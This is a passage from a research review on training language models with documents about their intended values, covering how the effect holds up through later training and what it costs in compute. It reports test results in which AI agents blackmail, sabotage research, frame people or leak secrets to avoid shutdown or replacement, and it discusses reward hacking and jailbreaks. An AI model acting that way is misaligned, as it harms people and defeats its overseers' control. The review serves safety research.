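Baines and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier study of model spec midtraining, in which a model reads documents about its intended values before it sees examples of them. They measured how often the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model misbehaved as an agent as they varied the share of fine-tuning examples that went against its intended values. When 2% of the examples did, the misbehaviour rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. At 20%, the rate was 67% even with the documents, the same as before any alignment training.

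### Rules that post-training does not demonstrate

Developers hope that documents will teach behaviour that post-training can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The examples all followed the charter, so nothing in post-training conflicted with the documents. On cases decided by the two missing clauses, the 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 53% of the time, against 19% for its control. The rates for the 27-billion-parameter model were 37% and 26%.

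Much of the documents' effect came from worked examples. Half of the charter documents applied the rules to a specific case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with more general descriptions, the rate at which the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter fell from 65% to 37%. The control's rate was 22%. A developer who wants to teach a behaviour without demonstrating it would lose most of the benefit.

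Another experiment measured how models' use of such rules declines as post-training increases. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of the language's rules and avoided four others. The table shows how often the models applied the four avoided rules when a problem called for them.

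| Model size | Document tokens | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 40 million | 39% | 41% | 8% |
| 31 billion | 40 million | 49% | 46% | 26% |
| 110 billion | 40 million | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| 12 billion | 22 million | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| 31 billion | 56 million | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| 110 billion | 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, every model followed less often the rules that the examples didn't demonstrate, although no example taught it to break them. With the same 40 million tokens of documents, the largest model kept no more of the rules than the smallest. When the number of tokens was proportional to model size, the largest model still used the rules at about two-thirds of its earlier rate. Developers may therefore need more documents for larger models, although these rules are coding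 conventions, and values might behave differently.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's effect too. Baines and colleagues added the changes from midtraining to a finished 26-billion-parameter chat model, then trained it on dispatching examples in which both motives led to the same choice. With supervised fine-tuning, the model given the charter documents led the control by 20 or 34 points, depending on which of their figures one uses. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the lead was 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it started with a modest lead that shrank slightly during the training. It sometimes quoted phrases from the charter documents in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

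The Python 4 results under reinforcement learning were more mixed. A 31-billion-parameter model's use of the undemonstrated rules rose during this training but levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

### Constitution documents at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a lasting benefit from training on documents. They used fictional tests in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The models they trained had finished pretraining before Anthropic published these tests, so they couldn't have learned about the tests from the web.

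Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, and added fictional stories about AIs who behave admirably and explain their reasons. The stories did not mention blackmail or resemble the tests. The researchers trained a base model on these texts and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% without the documents to 19% with a large, high-quality mixture. The rate was still falling when the mixture reached 350 million tokens, so a larger mixture might have lowered it further.

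Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether the benefit would survive reinforcement learning, using a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line. One version had only ordinary fine-tuning. The others were trained on the constitution documents, then on ordinary fine-tuning data, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers to questions about the model's values. All versions then had reinforcement learning on tasks that train a model to avoid harm. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage in the blackmail tests and in broader automated checks, and the researchers concluded that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other.

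Kutasov and colleagues also say that Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. This is weaker evidence that the documents helped, because Anthropic changed its other safety training at the same time. They add that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

The documents didn't fully shape the model's view of itself either. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. However, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. Baines and colleagues' models, by contrast, could recite their charter but did not follow it.

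### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between the studies.

| Study | Documents | Tokens of documents | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing the aligned action in scenarios like the test | About 5.5 billion, or 0.5 billion when added late | Light, with safety data on other subjects | Large gain on similar scenarios |
| OpenAI | The same kind | 340 million | Reasoning training, with no safety data | Small gain on similar scenarios, no consistent gain elsewhere |
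| Baines and colleagues | A fictional charter and its reasons | 1 million to 1 billion | Examples that fit or oppose the charter | Large gain, mostly lost after 2% opposing examples |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution, and stories about admirable AIs | Up to 350 million | Training to avoid harm | Large gain on unfamiliar tests, which lasted |

The number of tokens can't explain the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both used roughly 350 million tokens or fewer. Their models may differ in size, so the same number of documents might have a different effect, but neither company gives enough detail to tell.

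The content of the documents is a more plausible cause. OpenAI's documents were about fictional AIs in general, while many of Anthropic's described the character of the assistant the model would become. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of their tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so a model doesn't seem to apply everything it has learned about its own character to other AIs. It may also not apply everything it learns about other AIs to itself. The difference in content can't be the whole explanation, because stories about other AIs also reduced misalignment in Anthropic's experiments.

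The direction of later training probably matters more. The gains lasted through Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which rewarded the harmless behaviour that the documents also encouraged. They were inconsistent after OpenAI's, which rewarded correct answers and did not teach values. They mostly disappeared when Baines and colleagues used examples that rewarded the opposite of what the documents taught. The studies differ in many other ways, but this pattern would also explain why ordinary safety training and good documents seem to work well together.

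The tests also differ, and the two companies disagree less than their headline results suggest. In OpenAI's blackmail scenario, its model trained on aligned documents did better than both other versions, which agrees with Anthropic's result. The documents gave no consistent benefit on OpenAI's agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that test for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating.

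Other work supports this limit. Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour starts to misbehave more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that they also failed to prevent emergent misalignment that comes from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the checks that decide its reward.

Reward hacking is the most worrying case for a developer that uses a lot of reinforcement learning, because a few flawed tasks could act like the 164 conflicting examples in the charter experiment. If a coding task accepts a program that cheats, training rewards the model for behaviour its documents discouraged. The comparison is loose, because the experiment's conflicting examples were supervised and its other examples were uninformative about motive, while real training also includes data that reinforces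 good behaviour.

A direct test would train copies of the same base model on scenario documents, constitution documents or ordinary text, and then give each version reinforcement learning that rewards harmless behaviour, only correct answers, or some cheating. Researchers could compare the nine combinations on the same blackmail and coding tests at several points during the reinforcement learning. Part of this design already exists in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when reinforcement learning rewards misbehaviour in models trained to have a particular character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* trains a model on constitution documents and matching answers, followed by 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a Claude model judges each answer against the constitution. Sixty steps is a short run, so a test of heavier post-training would also have to vary the number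 of steps.

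## Whether the total cost across training falls

A developer that adds aligned documents to its pretraining data uses compute early in the hope that later safety work will need fewer resources or reduce capability less. The total cost falls only if the later savings exceed the early cost. Most studies look at one stage of training, so estimating the total requires combining figures from several studies.

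### What goes into the total

The total tax is the extra compute a developer needs, across all stages, to reach a fixed level of safety at a fixed level of capability. It has five terms:

$$T = P + E + S + D + C\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)$$

P is the compute for writing, scoring or filtering data, E is the extra pretraining compute, and S is the compute for safety post-training. D is any extra compute for running the finished model, such as for longer answers or a second model that monitors it.

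The last term converts lost capability into compute. C is the pretraining compute, and ρ is the finished model's equivalent compute as a fraction of C. A model with ρ = 0.95 needs about 5.3% more pretraining compute to match the baseline.

Let the subscript 0 stand for a developer that relies on post-training alone, and 1 for a developer that also uses alignment pretraining. The total falls if

$$P + E + C\left(\frac{1}{\rho_1}-\frac{1}{\rho_0}\right) < (S_0 - S_1) + (D_0 - D_1)$$

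The sum leaves out staff time and payments to human labellers. It also assumes that more compute can restore what the model lost, which is roughly true of general ability but not of knowledge of a subject that a filter removed. Treating safety as a single level is also a simplification, because a model can get better at resisting attacks without getting better values.

### Filling in the terms

Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 H100-hours. Their full synthetic set contained 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens, split almost evenly between aligned and misaligned AIs. The aligned half, about 5.5 billion tokens, was enough to fill its 1% share of the training data without repetition. A smaller set cost $500 per billion tokens to write. At that rate, the aligned half would cost about $2,750, the price of roughly 1,600 H100-hours at their compute prices. Training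 on 1% more tokens adds another 200 H100-hours.

At the same compute per token, their supervised fine-tuning took about 150 H100-hours. About 7% of its conversations were about safety, so the safety conversations took about 10 H100-hours.

Minder and colleagues used much more compute on preparation, mostly to generate their 2.7 billion tokens of reflections. Generating answers for all 483,000 conversations in their post-training pool took only about 160 GPU-hours. The 30,000 safety conversations in their standard mixture account for about 10 of those hours.

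| GPU-hours | Aligned documents throughout (Tice and colleagues) | Reflections throughout (Minder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One full pretraining run | 20,000 | 6,300 |
| Preparing the pretraining data | About 1,600 | About 13,600 |
| Extra pretraining compute | About 200 | Almost none |
| Safety share of supervised fine-tuning | About 10 | About 10 |

The two columns use different chips, and the last row counts training compute for the first team but mostly data writing for the second. These differences don't matter because the gap between the last row and the others is so large. Even if alignment pretraining had made every safety conversation unnecessary, it would have saved about 10 GPU-hours and used at least 1,800. In experiments like these, it can be worth the compute only if it makes the model more capable or cheaper to run, or reaches a level of safety that post-training can't.

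Commercial developers may have more post-training compute to save. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, though most of that reinforcement learning presumably trains capabilities. Writing the documents also makes up a smaller share of the total cost as models grow.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer is considering adding aligned documents throughout pretraining for a model with 100 times as many parameters as Tice and colleagues'. The pretraining run takes 100 units of compute. Most of the numbers in this budget are invented, and the last column marks which ones.

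| Term | Post-training alone | With aligned documents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents (P) | 0 | 0.1 | Estimated 8% of a run for Tice and colleagues, divided by 100 for model size |
| Extra pretraining (E) | 0 | 1.0 | Published share of tokens |
| Safety post-training (S) | 5.0 | 2.5 | Assumed |
| Extra compute in use (D) | 2.0 | 2.0 | Assumed |
| Lost capability | 5.3 (ρ = 0.95) | 4.2 (ρ = 0.96) | Assumed |
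| Total | 12.3 | 9.8 | |

The documents save 2.5 units here, but the result is sensitive to ρ. If they lowered ρ to 0.94 instead of raising it to 0.96, they would save only 0.3 units, and below about 0.938 they would raise the total. A loss equivalent to a little over 1% of compute is therefore enough to cancel the benefit of halving the safety post-training. Chance variation between runs is about that large, so a developer might not be able to tell from one pair of runs whether its total had gone up or down.

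The result also depends on the size of the safety post-training. If it took 0.5 units instead of 5, halving it would save only 0.25 units, while the documents would still take 1.1. To break even, the documents would then have to raise ρ from 0.95 to about 0.958.

### How much capability safety training costs

The most valuable thing alignment pretraining could preserve is probably the capability that models lose in safety training. Li, Chen and colleagues report loss before and after treatment in their experiments with 4chan text, which allows a rough estimate.

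With the invented exponent of 0.1 and the untreated clean model as the baseline, steering to a toxicity of 20 or less left the clean model with an equivalent compute of about 36%, compared with 83% for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. To match the baseline, the steered clean model would need 2.8 times the compute and the steered 4chan model 1.2 times. Including the 4chan text therefore lowered the total cost substantially, even though it looked like the worse choice before treatment, and it needed no expensive preparation. The advantage nearly vanished when supervised fine-tuning replaced steering.

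Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, seem especially vulnerable to this loss. Wang and colleagues describe one such model in which better safety came with larger losses of capability. Conversely, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on chains of reasoning can make a model much less safe. A developer that alternates between the two kinds of training may therefore lose capability to safety training more than once. The same paper cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off, so a developer can't use a single figure to budget for the loss.

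Better post-training may also remove much of the loss without any change to pretraining. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, analyse the loss one training step at a time. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the learning rate. Compared with a step that trains only reasoning, a step that trains both costs

$$\Delta^{\text{tax}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

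The cost is positive when the two gradients point in conflicting directions, so that a step toward safety is partly a step away from good reasoning. Their method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient before each step:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

If the safety and reasoning gradients are 120 degrees apart, the corrected safety gradient keeps 87% of its length. At 150 degrees it keeps half, so the model learns safety more slowly. To limit this, Sun and colleagues prefer reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient.

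They report that the method improved safety without reducing general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, and describe the tax as effectively eliminated. The mathematical guarantee is narrower, because it ignores terms proportional to the square of the learning rate and protects only the abilities that the reasoning examples exercise. The method also needs a warm-up stage, several sampled answers to each prompt, and another model to grade the answers to harmful prompts on four criteria. Part of the tax therefore shifts from lost capability to extra post-training compute.

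A total needs signed terms, which their definition of the tax lacks, so that a gain in one stage can offset a loss in another. If methods like this one work as well as reported, ρ₀ is already close to 1 and there is little capability left for alignment pretraining to save.

### Whether pretraining can replace safety examples

The worked budget assumes that aligned documents halve the amount of safety post-training. Minder and colleagues came close to testing this by varying the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0% to 60%, for models with and without reflections. The total stayed at 300,000 conversations, so more safety conversations meant fewer ordinary ones.

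Attacks succeeded much less often once the mixture contained some safety conversations, but raising their share above 5% reduced attacks' success little further. The models with reflections resisted attacks better than the others at every share, though they also benefited from the safety conversations. Scores on the constitution test and the moral dilemmas hardly changed with the share, and the models with early reflections still scored higher at every share.

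Safety conversations therefore mostly improved resistance to jailbreaks, while early reflections mostly improved choices on questions about values. This benefits safety but saves little compute. Cutting the safety share from 10% to 5% would avoid writing 15,000 answers, which takes about 5 GPU-hours.

The experiment doesn't rule out teaching values through post-training. Even the mixture with no safety conversations had some alignment content, because the generator had written the ordinary answers to fit the constitution too. The safety conversations came from collections of jailbreaks and other harmful prompts, so they weren't designed to help with moral dilemmas. A mixture with thousands of worked examples of moral dilemmas might have changed the value scores.

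Early reflections also added work to post-training. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same prompts instead of rewritten ones, the advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. Post-training has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining, a step they call persona binding. Rewriting 300,000 answers takes only about 100 GPU-hours, but a developer with millions of conversations from many sources would have to make all of them fit that character.

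The rewritten answers averaged about 254 tokens, compared with 397 for the originals. If the finished model's answers shrank in the same way, the model would be cheaper to run and D would fall, though users might find the shorter answers less useful.

One experiment found some direct substitution. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that should bring the article up. The model with early reflections still cited it, at 21% of its usual rate on average across five articles, while the ordinary model never did. By this measure, pretraining replaced about a fifth of what the examples taught, though citing an article is much easier than acting on it.

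Early reflections also did not remove the need for safety data after later updates. The researchers trained their finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, including those never trained on reflections. Without those examples, the models trained on early reflections kept a lead on values, but 13,000 GPU-hours of reflections did not prevent the rise in successful jailbreaks.

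### Fewer examples for the same result

The best evidence that one training stage can reduce the work needed in another comes from a much smaller intervention. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained finished base models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a written description of how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the spec.

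They first showed that the documents could determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

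In a more realistic test, the model works as a company's email agent, finds out that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Combining the documents with fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone left the rates at 48% and 14%, even when its examples included written reasoning. The documents alone also did much worse than the combination.

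Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a comparable result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did.

Whether the documents save training compute depends on the length of the examples they replace. If they let a developer use 2,000 examples instead of 80,000, the 78,000 saved examples would have to average more than about 525 tokens to outweigh the 41 million tokens of documents. Both quantities are tiny beside a pretraining run, so the main saving is in collecting and checking the examples. The documents also made it less important to train directly on written reasoning, which could help keep that reasoning useful for monitoring.

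The saving may shrink in models with heavy post-training. When fine-tuned on the largest amounts of data with reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions had almost no misalignment left to remove. This sweep used one training seed per setting, and Li, Wichers and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out whether the benefit lasts. OpenAI similarly found that the harm from midtraining on misaligned documents tended to disappear after reasoning training.

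Baines and colleagues found that when fine-tuning examples directly demonstrated five of the charter's rules, models learned those rules fully with or without the charter documents. So documents are worth paying for when examples are few, ambiguous or missing, but they may add nothing for a developer who has plenty of clear examples. A few contradictory examples can also undo the documents' effect, so a developer who uses documents to save money on examples would have to spend some of the savings on checking the examples that remain.

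### Adding documents early or late

When the documents are added affects total compute more than any other choice. The final-stage variant that Tice and colleagues tested takes about 36 H100-hours at their usual compute per token. Trying five versions of the documents this way would take under 200 H100-hours, plus post-training for each version, compared with 100,000 for five full runs.

After post-training, the final-stage model did nearly as well, choosing the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had ten times as many aligned documents throughout. Each figure comes from one run, so the 2-point difference could be chance. In the worked budget, late documents would reduce the cost of writing and training from 1.1 units to about 0.2, including the ordinary text repeated in the final stage.

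However, gains from adding alignment documents late may be fragile. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on synthetic documents meant to make it more compassionate toward animals, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. The paper suggests that mixing such documents in throughout pretraining might work better. The effects of Tice and colleagues' final-stage documents survived far more post-training, but their test scenarios closely resembled the documents.

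In Minder and colleagues' models, reflections added early in training were better for values, and those added late were enough for resistance to jailbreaks. A developer that wants both can write the reflections once and train on them at both stages, as the researchers did for one model. The researchers' late stage took 1,900 GPU-hours, mainly because the documents were padded with empty tokens, and they expect packing the documents tightly to remove most of the extra compute.

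The formula leaves out the risk that a flaw in the documents would force a repeat of the run, which would add another 100 units. In the worked budget, a 2.5% chance of a repeat would cancel the expected saving of 2.5 units.

A developer could test documents by adding them to an existing model late in training, then put the best ones into the next full run. But a developer relying on this test would have rejected Minder and colleagues' reflections as a way to improve choices on the dilemmas, because adding them late had no effect there. Training a small model from scratch would also have been a poor test, since the benefit barely showed at 1.7 billion parameters. A developer that wants to add documents early to improve a model's values would therefore have to commit a full run to them without having been able to test their main benefit.
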